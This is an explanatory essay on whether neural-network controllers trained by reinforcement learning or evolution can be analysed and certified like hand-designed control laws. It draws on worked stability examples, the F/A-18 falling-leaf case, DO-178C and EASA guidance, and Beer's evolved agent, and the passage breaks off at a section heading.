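# Can a learned controller be predicted and verified like a hand-designed one?

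## Controllers, learned policies and hybrid systems

A controller is a device or program that takes measurements from a machine and returns commands to it, so that the machine holds a temperature, follows a course or keeps its balance. Traditionally, an engineer derives the controller's rule from a mathematical model of the machine and writes it down. Researchers now often train a neural network in simulation instead, and the rule exists only as a long list of numerical weights. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list household assistants, autonomous vehicles and medical assistants among the uses becoming feasible for robots trained this way. They also report that the formal analysis developed for earlier controllers is difficult to apply to neural networks. The question is how much of that analysis still works on a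 trained controller.

Control engineers call the machine or process under control the *plant*. Its *state* is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the plant does next. *Motion Planning for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a simple walking robot with six such numbers: the angles of the planted leg, the swinging leg and the torso, and the speed at which each angle is changing. The *policy* is the rule that turns the controller's measurements into an action. An engineer derives the policy of a hand-designed controller, while a learned policy comes from reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm and is usually a neural network.

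A controller's measurements can be very different from the state of the system it controls. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated model racing car whose state consists of four numbers, two for position and one each for speed and heading. The policy receives 1,081 distances to the nearest wall from a laser scanner instead of those four numbers, and it returns an acceleration and a steering angle.

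Engineers analyse the plant and policy together as a *closed loop*. The action changes the state, which changes the next measurement, which changes the next action. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) calls this the fundamental difficulty with networks in feedback, because any looseness in an estimate of the network's output feeds back into its input and grows over time. Once an engineer substitutes the policy into the plant's equations, the action is no longer a free choice, so without disturbances each starting state leads to one sequence of later states, called its *trajectory*. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states whose trajectories settle into the intended state or cycle.

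### Smooth motion and sudden jumps

Many plants combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. A walking robot swings a leg smoothly through the air, and then the robot's joint speeds change almost instantly when the foot hits the floor. Engineers model such a plant as a *hybrid system*. *Robust Stability and Control for Systems That Combine Continuous-Time and Discrete-Time Dynamics* (Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel, 2009) builds the model from four parts: a set of states in which the system flows, a differential equation for the flow, a set of states in which it jumps, and a rule that gives the state after the jump.

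*Virtual Constraints and Hybrid Zero Dynamics for Realizing Underactuated Bipedal Locomotion* (Grizzle and Chevallereau, 2017) gives a hybrid model of a robot with point feet on flat ground. While one foot is down and the other is in the air, Newtonian mechanics gives an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x holds the joint angles and speeds and u the motor torques. The switching condition is that the swinging foot reaches height zero while moving downward. Without the requirement of downward motion, the model would also register an impact as the foot left the ground. At impact, a jump rule, x⁺ = Δ(x⁻), takes the state just before impact to the state just after. The angles stay the same and the speeds change abruptly, because the model treats the collision as instantaneous and assumes that the foot doesn't bounce. The rule also swaps the labels of the two legs, since the leg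 that was swinging now carries the robot. The differential equation then applies again, starting from the new state, until the next footfall.

In this picture, walking is a closed curve in state space with a jump in it. It doesn't need a controller. *Dynamic Walking* (2020) shows a two-legged mechanism with no motor torque that settles into such a cycle on a five-degree downward slope.

A hybrid system can also be described as a set of *modes*, each with its own equation of motion, together with conditions for leaving each mode and resets that apply when the system leaves it. Goebel and colleagues show how to translate such a model into their own framework. A switch between modes need not be a physical event. For the racing car, Ivanov and colleagues made each type of track segment a mode, so the system switches modes when the car leaves a straight and enters a bend.

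### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each moment of a run. It might add points for forward speed, subtract some for energy use and subtract many for falling. The network starts with random weights. The training program puts the simulated plant in a starting state drawn at random from some range, lets the network control it, and records states, actions and rewards. It then adjusts the weights so that actions which preceded higher reward become more likely, and repeats the process. For example, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained each of their policies for two million simulated time steps in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The training objective is typically the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below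 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each whole run. It keeps a population of candidate networks, tests each in simulation, usually from several starting states, and uses the average score as the candidate's fitness. It discards the poor candidates, copies the good ones with small random changes to their weights, may mix the weights of two parents, and tests the new generation in the same way. Some versions also add or remove neurons and connections. After some hundreds of generations, the designer takes the best network, although neither a person nor any part of the algorithm has calculated why its weights should work.

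Both procedures reward average performance over sampled starting states. Suppose a policy makes a robot fall from one starting state in two hundred, and a fall scores zero. The falls lower the policy's average score by about half a percent, so it still scores higher than a policy that never falls but walks one percent slower. A high average therefore doesn't establish stability, which is a claim about every starting state in some set.

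### A controller in one variable

The following closed loop is small enough to work out by hand. The plant has a single number x as its state and moves in steps:

x' = 1.2x + u

Here x' means the value of x one step later. (It is not a rate of change. With a rate of change the same numbers would give a different and much worse controller.) Left alone, x grows by a fifth at every step, like a broom tipping away from upright. The motor can add or subtract at most 1 per step. An engineer who wants to bring x to zero might write

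u = −clip(0.7x, −1, 1)

where clip returns 0.7x if that lies between −1 and 1, and the nearer limit otherwise. Each number has a reason. The 0.7 turns 1.2x into 0.5x, so that near zero the state halves at every step, and the limits are those of the motor.

Now take a neural network. The most common building block is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With the limits fixed at −1 and 1,

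clip(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1

For z below −1 both units give zero and the result is −1. Between −1 and 1 only the first unit is on, and (z + 1) − 1 = z. Above 1 both are on, and (z + 1) − (z − 1) − 1 = 1. So the engineer's law is identical to

u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1)

which is a neural network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. If a training run had happened to end at these weights, it would have produced the same controller, and everything provable about one would hold for the other.

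Substituting the law into the plant gives a closed loop with three modes:

- x' = 0.5x, when |x| is at most 10/7 (about 1.43)
- x' = 1.2x − 1, when x is above 10/7
- x' = 1.2x + 1, when x is below −10/7

Time moves in steps here, so there is no smooth flow and no impact, but the switching of a hybrid system remains. In the upper mode, x = 5 is a balance point, because 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. Measure the distance from it: 5 − x' = 1.2(5 − x). A state a little below 5 therefore falls further below it, by a factor of 1.2 per step, until it drops into the middle mode and halves its way to zero. A state above 5 moves away upward by the same factor and never comes back. The lower mode mirrors this at −5. The region of attraction is thus exactly |x| < 5. Two runs, from either side of the boundary, look like this:

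| Step | Start at 4.9 | Start at 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.900 | 5.100 |
| 1 | 4.880 | 5.120 |
| 5 | 4.751 | 5.249 |
| 10 | 4.381 | 5.619 |
| 15 | 3.459 | 6.541 |
| 20 | 1.166 | 8.834 |
| 25 | 0.036 | 14.540 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 28.738 |

For the first five steps or so, an observer would have trouble telling the success from the failure.

No policy, learned or hand-designed, could recover from beyond the boundary at 5, because the plant's own growth there, 0.2x per step, exceeds the motor's strongest push. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) lists as a basic fact that closed loops containing unstable plants are "only locally stable". Stein thought that engineers knew this but did not always take it seriously enough, and he illustrated the danger with the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen prototype.

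A policy can do worse than the motor allows, though, and training may not reveal it. Suppose a second network computes −clip(0.7x, −0.5, 0.5), using only half the motor's strength. Its balance point is at 2.5, so its region of attraction is half as wide as the first network's. The two networks return the same action for |x| up to 0.7, so they would earn the same score if every state visited in training lay in that range.

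### Networks made of flat pieces

The two-neuron result holds for any network of ReLUs. For a given pattern of on and off neurons, each neuron that is on computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and each neuron that is off outputs zero. Composing these functions gives another weighted sum plus a constant, so the whole network reduces to a single formula, u = Kx + c, for all inputs that share the pattern. A function of this form, linear plus a constant, is called *affine*. The network as a whole is *piecewise affine*, which means that flat-sided regions called polyhedra tile the input space, with one affine formula on each, and the formulas agree where regions meet.

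A trained network has many more regions than the example above. The two neurons in that example allow four on-off patterns, of which three occur (0.7x can't be both above 1 and below −1). Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, developed a program that lists a network's regions. A small random network with two inputs and twenty hidden neurons had 166 of them. That is far below the million or so conceivable patterns, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also finds that randomly initialised deep networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. But the count still grows quickly. According to Vincent and Schwager, the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs is a better guide to the number of regions than the count of conceivable patterns, and a few hundred neurons can produce between 100,000 and a million regions.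 Everett adds that exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice it can take prohibitively long for networks of reasonable size.

A single run passes through only the regions along its path. Cohan and colleagues trained policies with 32 to 192 neurons on four simulated locomotion tasks and counted how many region boundaries the trajectories crossed. The count grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. During training, the number of crossings along the finished policy's path rose by only about half, though one might expect training to divide the regions much more finely there to allow finer control.

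Engineers also write piecewise affine laws whenever they use gain scheduling, which assigns different linear laws to different operating conditions, as Cohan and colleagues point out. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next several steps. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, an engineer can solve that problem in advance for all states, which gives a piecewise affine law. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, prove that ReLU networks can represent this law exactly. The number of regions in the law can also grow exponentially with the number of steps ahead and the number of constraints. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that in practice people train the network to approximate such a law, so the exact match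 is mostly theoretical.

A law with many pieces is not necessarily learned, although learned laws commonly have very many. A sharper difference is that a learned law comes without a rationale for its pieces. In a predictive controller, each region's formula comes from an optimisation problem that explains it. For example, the law backs off in one region because a constraint binds there. Training leaves no such record. It could equally have returned the two-neuron law with one neuron's input weight and bias doubled and its output weight halved, which computes the same function but hides the 0.7. Anyone can undo this rescaling with two neurons, but with two hundred it is hard to know where to begin.

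The inputs also differ. An engineer's control law typically acts on a few estimated state variables, whereas the racing car's policy acts on 1,081 laser readings, so analyzing the closed loop requires a model of the scanner's readings in every possible state. The car's networks used smooth activation functions rather than ReLUs, which gives them curved surfaces instead of flat pieces, but control theory already deals with smooth nonlinear functions. None of these differences requires a new kind of mathematics, though they make the analysis longer and sometimes too long to finish.

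### Which predictions, and how sure

Predictions about a closed loop vary in strength. The weakest concerns a single run, such as where x will be twenty steps after starting at 4.9. A region of attraction covers every starting state inside it, but describes only where each run ends up. Keeping a car off the walls requires bounds on every state along the way, which reachable sets provide. A guarantee for all time usually relies on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that decreases along every trajectory.

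How a prediction is checked matters as much as the prediction itself. The two runs in the table test only two starting states. The identity 5 − x' = 1.2(5 − x), with its mirror image and the halving near zero, proves the outcome for every starting state, but only if the plant really multiplies x by 1.2. If the true factor is 1.25, the balance point moves from 5 to 4, and the run from 4.9 that looked safe now escapes. A model error of about four percent has removed a fifth of the region of attraction, and no proof about the model could have revealed this. Everett remarks that some gap between the design model and the deployed system is usual. Any method of analysing a learned controller therefore has to be judged by which predictions it delivers, how anyone can check them, and how far they can be trusted when the real plant differs from the equations.

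## What a hand-designed controller has to show

Engineers put a new control law through a fairly fixed routine before an aircraft or a robot depends on it. Seiler, Balas and Packard describe the aircraft version in *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques*. Engineers first apply linear analysis to the closed loop at many steady flight conditions, then simulate the full equations. Aviation authorities set separate requirements for the software that implements the control law. Both sets of requirements were developed for controllers that people wrote, and they are the natural standard for judging a learned one. The standard is imperfect, though. The F/A-18 fighter's original control law has comfortable margins by the usual measures, but the aircraft still went out of control repeatedly.

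### From a model to stability margins

The routine begins with a model of the plant, which means equations of motion with actual numbers for the masses, lengths and forces in them. The engineer then looks for a state that the system can hold, such as a steady turn at constant speed. Aircraft engineers call such a condition *trim*. Near it they *linearise* the equations, replacing every curve with its tangent. An equation dx/dt = f(x, u) becomes

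dδ/dt = Aδ + Bv

where δ is the deviation of the state from trim, v is the deviation of the command, and the matrices A and B hold the slopes of f. A linear control law v = −Kδ turns this into dδ/dt = (A − BK)δ.

The eigenvalues of A − BK are the rates at which the basic patterns of motion grow or shrink. One such pattern in an aircraft is the Dutch roll, a combined rolling and yawing from side to side. The patterns all die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part or, when time moves in steps, a magnitude below 1. The one-variable plant x' = 1.2x + u has the eigenvalue 1.2 on its own and, as long as x is near zero, 0.5 under the engineer's law.

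Eigenvalues establish stability only if the model is right, so engineers also calculate how much model error the loop can tolerate. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the strength of the controller's response can change before the loop becomes unstable. Suppose the motor responds k times as strongly as the engineer assumed. Near zero the closed loop becomes x' = (1.2 − 0.7k)x, which is stable when k lies between 2/7 and 22/7, or about 0.29 and 3.14. In decibels (20 log₁₀ k), the usual unit, the loop tolerates an increase of 9.9 dB and a decrease of 10.9 dB.

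The *phase margin* is the extra lag that the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle within one cycle of an oscillation. In the example it is about 56 degrees of an oscillation that takes about ten steps per cycle, or about 1.6 steps of delay. The controller therefore still brings x to zero when it acts on a measurement one step old. If the measurement is two steps old, small deviations oscillate and grow.

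Certification of a flight control law typically requires at least 6 dB of gain margin (a factor of two) and 45 degrees of phase margin, according to *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, 2011). The one-variable controller and the network that uses only half the motor's strength both meet these requirements with the same margins, because the two laws are identical near zero. But the controller's region of attraction is |x| < 5, while the network's is |x| < 2.5. Linear analysis cannot show this difference because it comes entirely from the motor limits, which the linear approximation at zero leaves out.

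The engineer therefore has to estimate the region of attraction separately. For a system with one variable, this takes a few lines of algebra. For an aircraft or a robot, the engineer usually runs a *Monte Carlo* study instead, simulating the full equations from many randomly chosen starting states. The engineer then tests the real machine and, if the results disagree with the model, revises the control law or the model and starts again.

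### A gait with 36 state variables

A walking robot has no steady state to linearise around, so engineers analyse its repeating cycle instead. *Dynamically Stable 3D Quadrupedal Walking with Multi-Domain Hybrid System Models* (Akbari Hamed, Ma and Ames, 2018) does this for Vision 60, a four-legged robot that weighs about 20 kilograms and has three motors in each leg. The model has 18 position variables, six for the body and twelve for the joints. With the corresponding speeds, that makes 36 state variables.

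They chose an amble, a gait in which the robot stands alternately on two legs and on one. A cycle has eight phases, each with its own equation of motion, and a jump rule connects each phase to the next. When a foot lifts off, the state carries over unchanged. When a foot lands, conservation of momentum determines the new speeds. An optimisation program then searched for a periodic motion that satisfied these equations and the robot's physical limits. Because the left and right halves of the cycle mirror each other, the program had to solve for only four phases. This problem had 344 unknowns and 583 constraints, and solving it took 85 seconds on a laptop.

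Akbari Hamed and colleagues then designed a control law to hold the robot to this motion. It uses *virtual constraints*, which are combinations of position variables that the motors force to follow a planned curve, as though a mechanical linkage joined them. The planned values depend on how far the robot has moved forward rather than on time. When two feet are on the ground, the legs, the body and the ground form a closed chain, so the motors can't set every joint's position independently. In those phases, the engineers controlled the forward speed of one standing leg's hip instead of that leg's knee angle and one of its hip angles.

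To test stability, they calculated how a small deviation at one point in the cycle would have changed by the same point one cycle later. The Poincaré map describes this change, and the gait is stable if the eigenvalues of the map's linearisation, a matrix, all have magnitudes below 1. The first design, based on physical intuition, failed this test. Its largest eigenvalue by magnitude was −1.035, so a deviation would change sign every cycle and grow by 3.5 percent. It would take about twenty cycles to double, so someone watching the first few would probably have thought the gait was stable.

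A computer then did most of the revision. The virtual constraints for one phase contain 180 adjustable numbers. A program estimated how the eigenvalue matrix would respond to small changes in these numbers, chose a change that would make deviations shrink faster, and repeated this from the new values. After four rounds of about half an hour each, the largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.9563. At that rate, a deviation halves in about sixteen cycles. In a simulation of 150 steps, the robot settled into the gait, and its heading settled too.

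The "hand-designed" gait thus contains 180 numbers that no person chose, which makes it less different from a trained network than the name suggests. However, the program worked directly on the eigenvalues that determine stability, whereas training works on average reward. The engineers also derived the structure that the numbers fit into, so each number has a known role, which is to weight a given joint in a given constraint.

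Eigenvalues describe only small deviations, and Akbari Hamed and colleagues did not calculate a region of attraction, so their analysis doesn't show how hard a push the robot would survive. They left experiments on the actual robot to later work.

A readable control law can also depend heavily on numbers that are hard to measure. *Adaptive control of underactuated planar pronking hexapod* (Er and Ankarali, 2021) simulates a six-legged robot that leaps with all its legs together. At the top of each leap, the controller calculates the landing angle and leg lengths that should bring the next leap to the desired height and speed. It uses an approximate map from one leap to the next that depends on the robot's mass and the stiffness and damping of its legs. Wrong values for stiffness or mass shifted the resulting leaps roughly in proportion to the error. With wrong damping, forward speed was off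 in the same direction whether the assumed value was too high or too low.

Er and Ankarali's remedy was to have the controller compare each leap with the predicted one and adjust its stiffness value accordingly. Some error would remain even with perfect measurements, because the equations for the machine's motion on the ground have no exact solution that a controller could use. To predict what the machine will do, the engineer therefore needs the right numbers in the plant model and a good enough approximation to its motion, as well as the written control law.

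### The F/A-18 and the falling leaf

From the early 1980s, the US Navy's F/A-18 Hornet was prone to an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf. The aircraft rolls from side to side at up to about 120 degrees per second and yaws at up to about 50. Its angle of attack, the angle between the nose and the oncoming air as seen from the side, can reach 70 degrees. Sideslip, the same angle as seen from above, swings up to 40 degrees each way. The Navy lost eighteen Hornets to the motion in about two decades. Extensive checks before the aircraft entered service had not revealed the problem, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that engineers often blame the difficulty of modelling the aerodynamics.

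In 2001 the Navy's aviation command and Boeing revised the control law. The main change was to feed sideslip and its rate of change back to the ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. No sensor measures either quantity, so the software computes both from other signals. In flight tests that included aggressive manoeuvres, the new law suppressed the falling leaf on the closely related Super Hornet.

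That gave analysts an unusual chance to compare two hand-designed laws for very similar aircraft, one known to be bad and the other good. Chakraborty and colleagues built a model from published flight data and linearised it at eight turning conditions, with bank angles from 0 to 35 degrees and with or without 10 degrees of sideslip. They calculated the usual margins for each control surface in turn. They also applied *μ-analysis*, a more advanced linear technique that finds the smallest modelling error that could make the loop unstable. The analyst must specify the kind of error. In one version, each control surface may respond wrongly to its own command. In another, a command to one surface may also affect the others.

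| Linear measure | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin, ailerons | 43.4 dB | 38.3 dB |
| Gain margin, rudder | 20.8 dB | 20.5 dB |
| Phase margin, rudder | 68.7° | 69.5° |
| Phase margin, tailplane | 66.8° | 66.8° |
| Tolerated error, surfaces independent | 53% | 55% |
| Tolerated error, with leakage between surfaces | 33% | 49% |

The gain and phase margins are for the steepest turn with sideslip, the worst of the eight conditions, and the two error figures are for the worst of the turns with sideslip. The two laws have nearly the same margins by the usual calculation. Both far exceed the requirement of 6 dB and 45 degrees, and the original law has slightly larger margins on the ailerons. A stricter calculation, which varied gain and phase in all channels at once, gave both laws a phase margin of about 40 degrees in the turn with sideslip. This is below the requirement,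 and it doesn't distinguish the good law from the bad one either.

The revised law does clearly better in several of the more advanced linear tests. It tolerates more leakage between surfaces and stays stable with errors in the aerodynamic coefficients about 1.3 times as large as the original law can handle. Chakraborty and colleagues also calculated the most sideslip that a disturbance to the ailerons and rudder could cause, given such errors. In the turns with sideslip, the figure for the revised law was less than a third of that for the original. These results are a success for linear analysis, and they recommend wider use of such methods. But Chakraborty and colleagues already knew that the falling leaf couples roll and yaw and involves large sideslip, so they knew which errors and which response to examine. An engineer in 1980 who saw only the figures for the original law would have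 had little reason to expect a dangerous oscillation. The linearised model of the aircraft can't produce a falling leaf at all.

A companion paper of the same title estimated the regions of attraction. The model now had seven states, six for the aircraft and one for the controller. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the size of a disturbance by dividing the deviation in each state by a typical range, squaring the results and adding them. For example, a sideslip of 10 degrees on its own has size 1, and so does a change of 25 degrees in angle of attack. All disturbances up to a given size form an ellipsoid around the trim condition. They sought the largest ellipsoid from which the aircraft always recovers.

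They bounded the size of this ellipsoid from above and below. For the upper bound, they simulated random starting states on a large ellipsoid, shrank it by half a percent each time a run diverged, and continued for up to two million runs per control law. This gives a size at which they know of at least one failure. For the lower bound, they looked for a Lyapunov function V that decreases along every trajectory within some region V ≤ c. Trajectories can't leave such a region and all settle at trim, so any ellipsoid that fits inside it is safe. The search works only for polynomial equations, so they first fitted cubic polynomials to the aircraft model. They then had to prove that certain polynomials are never negative, which a computer can do by writing each one as a sum of squares.

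| Estimate of the largest safe ellipsoid | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, V from the linearised model | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Proved, best quadratic V found | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Proved, best fourth-degree V found | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Smallest size with a known failure | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The Lyapunov function from the linearised model proves recovery only from disturbances hundreds of times smaller than the smallest one known to cause failure. The fourth-degree function, which took between seven and eight hours to compute for each law, closes most of that gap. It proves that the original law recovers from sideslips of up to 14 degrees and the revised law from sideslips of up to 21 degrees, if nothing else is disturbed. Across all seven dimensions, the proved region of the revised law has 14.3 times the volume of the original's. As in the one-variable example, two laws with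 nearly the same margins have very different regions of attraction.

The sizes of the proved regions are less reliable than the comparison between them. The region for the revised law extends to an angle of attack of 72 degrees, but Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the polynomials only up to about 45 degrees, and their aerodynamic data ended at 60. They had no data for flight with sideslip, although sideslip is central to the falling leaf. The proof also leaves out the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. In the one-variable example, leaving out the motor limit would wrongly make the region of attraction the whole number line.

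Chakraborty and colleagues therefore checked the result against simulations of the full aircraft model, including the limits on the control surfaces. The full model recovered from every starting state they sampled inside the proved regions. It also recovered from the starting states where the polynomial version had failed. It failed only when they enlarged those disturbances by about 30 percent for the original control law and 10 percent for the revised one. These simulations support the result but don't prove it for the full model.

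This analysis came ten years after the control law had been fixed, and Chakraborty and colleagues write that certification typically involved no nonlinear methods of this kind. Their method also works only up to about seven to ten states, far fewer than the walking robot's 36. Most hand-designed controllers have no proved region of attraction, so it would be unfair to demand one from every learned controller as if hand-designed ones already met that standard.

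### Requirements traced to code

A control law can be sound on paper and wrong in the computer. For airborne software the main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The required effort depends on the worst consequence of a software failure:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
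|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and decision, and every condition shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | No coverage requirement |

The core of the standard is traceability. Engineers break each high-level requirement down into detailed ones and write code to satisfy them. They record which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code satisfies. They write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests run, which is called *structural coverage*. If the tests never run a line, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

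At Level A the tests must satisfy *modified condition/decision coverage*. Suppose the software permits reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. The tests must show that changing either condition alone can change the decision. Three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. These tests would detect the error if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

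Coverage works because the decisions in a programmer's code correspond to cases someone had in mind. The engineer's law u = −clip(0.7x, −1, 1) could be coded as three branches, which return −1 when 0.7x is above 1, 1 when 0.7x is below −1, and −0.7x otherwise. Full coverage needs a test in each branch, for example at x = 2, x = −2 and x = 0. The branches are also the three modes of the closed loop, so the code has the same structure as the behaviour.

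The equivalent network's program instead computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each neuron and applies the ReLU. The only decision that depends on x is whether a sum is negative. At x = 0 the first neuron's sum is 1 and the second neuron's is −1, so a single test runs every statement and takes that decision both ways. Since the decision has only one condition, this test also meets the Level A criterion. But it exercises only the middle mode, so it doesn't check what happens when the motor reaches its limit.

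The same test at x = 0 also gives full coverage of the half-strength network, which runs the same program with different constants. It would probably also give full coverage of a network with a million random weights, which could not fly an aircraft. Nearly everything that distinguishes a good network controller from a bad one is in the weights, and coverage measures only whether the loops that read them have run.

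Besides coverage, DO-178C requires engineers to test every requirement, and a requirement about the motor limit would lead to tests at large x. The standard also requires them to verify tables of constants that the software reads. They can check each entry in a table of gains against the calculation that produced it, but nobody can say what the correct value of an individual weight in a trained network would be, so there is nothing to verify it against.

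Testing every flat piece of the network's function would give more informative coverage, but a network of a few hundred neurons can have too many pieces to test. Even a complete account of the network's outputs would leave out the plant, where an error of about four percent is enough to make the run from 4.9 fail.

Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that guarantees about an autonomous system depend on more than its neural network. He adds that tools for analysing a network alone can handle large networks, but the estimates from tools for analysing the whole closed loop loosen quickly. In practice, their guarantees last for seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

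### New standards for trained models

Aviation bodies have recognised that the old standards fit trained models badly. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE created a joint committee on the subject in 2019. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examines how and why existing standards can't be reliably used for AI and lists the concerns a new one must address. EUROCAE's page on its half of the committee, *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for a trained controller. Training involves chance, but once the weights are fixed, an ordinary policy network always returns the same command for the same input. The harder problem is that individual weights can't be traced to requirements.

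The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has proposed replacing that link with *learning assurance*. In its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, EASA asks the developer to define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The developer must then show that the training and test data cover this domain, document how training led to the final model, and give evidence that the model performs well on new inputs. The developer must also verify the model again once it is installed on the aircraft's computer. In effect, the data and the training procedure get the kind of scrutiny that DO-178C applies to requirements and code.

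These demands suit a network that recognises runways in photographs, because it learns from a fixed set of labelled examples and an engineer can check whether fog or night landings are missing. A controller trained by reinforcement learning instead learns from the states it visits in a simulator, and these change whenever its policy changes. For this kind of controller, the equivalent of good data would be an accurate simulator and a wide range of starting states. EASA's 2024 paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025 the agency took a step from guidance towards regulation by opening a consultation on a first set of formal provisions for trustworthy AI in aviation.

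The joint committee's standard will be numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. It is meant to give developers and authorities an agreed process for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Its publication was still unconfirmed in October 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. In August of that year, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, while the working group's page listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. By then the committee had published only two supporting reports, the gap analysis and a taxonomy.

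Even with a finished process standard, the control engineer would still have much to do. Good records of data and training make it easier to find out why a controller failed and may prevent some failures, but they don't show the starting states from which an aircraft recovers, called the region of attraction. The original Hornet law had a clear rationale, and complete documentation would not have widened its region of attraction.

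### Five questions for a learned controller

The two traditions suggest five questions to ask of any controller, whoever or whatever designed it.

1. *Is there a model?* The policy itself is rarely the obstacle, since a trained network is already a formula, if a long one. The plant is harder, and so are the sensors when a policy acts on laser readings or camera images. A model also has a range of validity, which for the Hornet ended well short of the region that the analysis covered.

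2. *Can anyone predict a run before it happens?* The prediction should be specific enough to be wrong, such as x = 1.166 after twenty steps from a start at 4.9. For a gait, a prediction of the next footfall or the next leap may be enough.

3. *From which starting states does it work?* A list of successful runs is a weak answer and a proved region is a strong one. Akbari Hamed and colleagues gave neither for their quadruped beyond small deviations from the gait.

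4. *With what margin?* This includes errors in the model, delays and the strength of the motors, as well as the distance from normal operation to the edge of the region of attraction. The Hornet shows that a controller can have plenty of one kind of margin and too little of another.

5. *Does testing agree?* Tests should compare the machine's behaviour with a prediction made beforehand, including near the predicted boundary, where a wrong model is most likely to show. A simulation that uses the same equations as the analysis can catch mistakes in the algebra, but it can't catch mistakes in the equations.

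## Explaining an evolved controller from its equations

A controller that exists only in simulation has a perfect model, because the simulator's equations are the plant. This makes it a good test of how much of a trained network's behaviour an analyst can explain. Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) is an unusually thorough attempt, with 35 pages on one controller of fourteen neurons. Beer wanted to know whether the mathematics of dynamical systems could account for a simple act of perception.

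### Circles, diamonds and fourteen neurons

Beer's agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along a floor while an object falls towards it. The agent should end up under a circle and well away from a diamond. The circle is 30 units across, and the diamond has sides of 30, so it is about 42.4 wide. Seven rays fan upwards from the agent over an angle of 30 degrees. Each ray that meets the object sends a signal to its own sensory neuron, and the signal is stronger when the object is nearer. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also feed one another and drive two motor neurons that push in opposite directions. The left and right halves of the network mirror each other.

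Every neuron obeys an equation of the same form:

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron i. The term −sᵢ makes the state decay towards zero when nothing drives it. The sum is over the outputs of the other neurons, each multiplied by its connection weight wⱼᵢ. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps every output between 0 and 1. The bias θ sets how much drive a neuron needs before it responds, and the gain g sets how sharply it responds. Iᵢ is the signal from a ray, so it is zero except in sensory neurons. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron reacts. The states persist from one moment to the next, which gives the network a memory, so the same ray readings can produce different motions at different times.

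Two more equations complete the closed loop. The object's height y above the agent falls at a constant rate, dy/dt = −3, and its horizontal position x relative to the agent changes in proportion to the difference between the two motor outputs. The state of the whole system is therefore sixteen numbers, one for each of the fourteen neurons and two for the object's position.

Beer calls this a hybrid dynamical system because a ray's signal jumps between zero and a nonzero value when the edge of an object crosses the ray. The lines along which an edge just touches a ray divide the state space into cells, each with its own smooth equation of motion. The state's rate of change jumps at these lines, but the state itself stays continuous, unlike a walking robot's joint speeds, which jump at footfall.

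An evolutionary algorithm set the weights, biases, time constants and sensory gain. It scored each candidate on 24 falls with evenly spaced starting positions, rewarding closeness to circles and distance from diamonds. After 80 generations, the best network scored 99.83% on those 24 falls. Beer then tested it on 10,000 random starting positions, and its mean score dropped to 97.08%.

The agent loses points in several narrow ranges of starting positions very close to the centreline. One of these failures is unavoidable. If a diamond falls exactly down the middle, the body, the network and the surroundings are all symmetric, so nothing can tip the agent to one side and it catches the diamond. The agent also performs poorly on circles in two broader ranges between the starting positions used in evolution, where a low score could not have lowered a candidate's fitness.

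### Why the agent catches objects that are nearly diamonds

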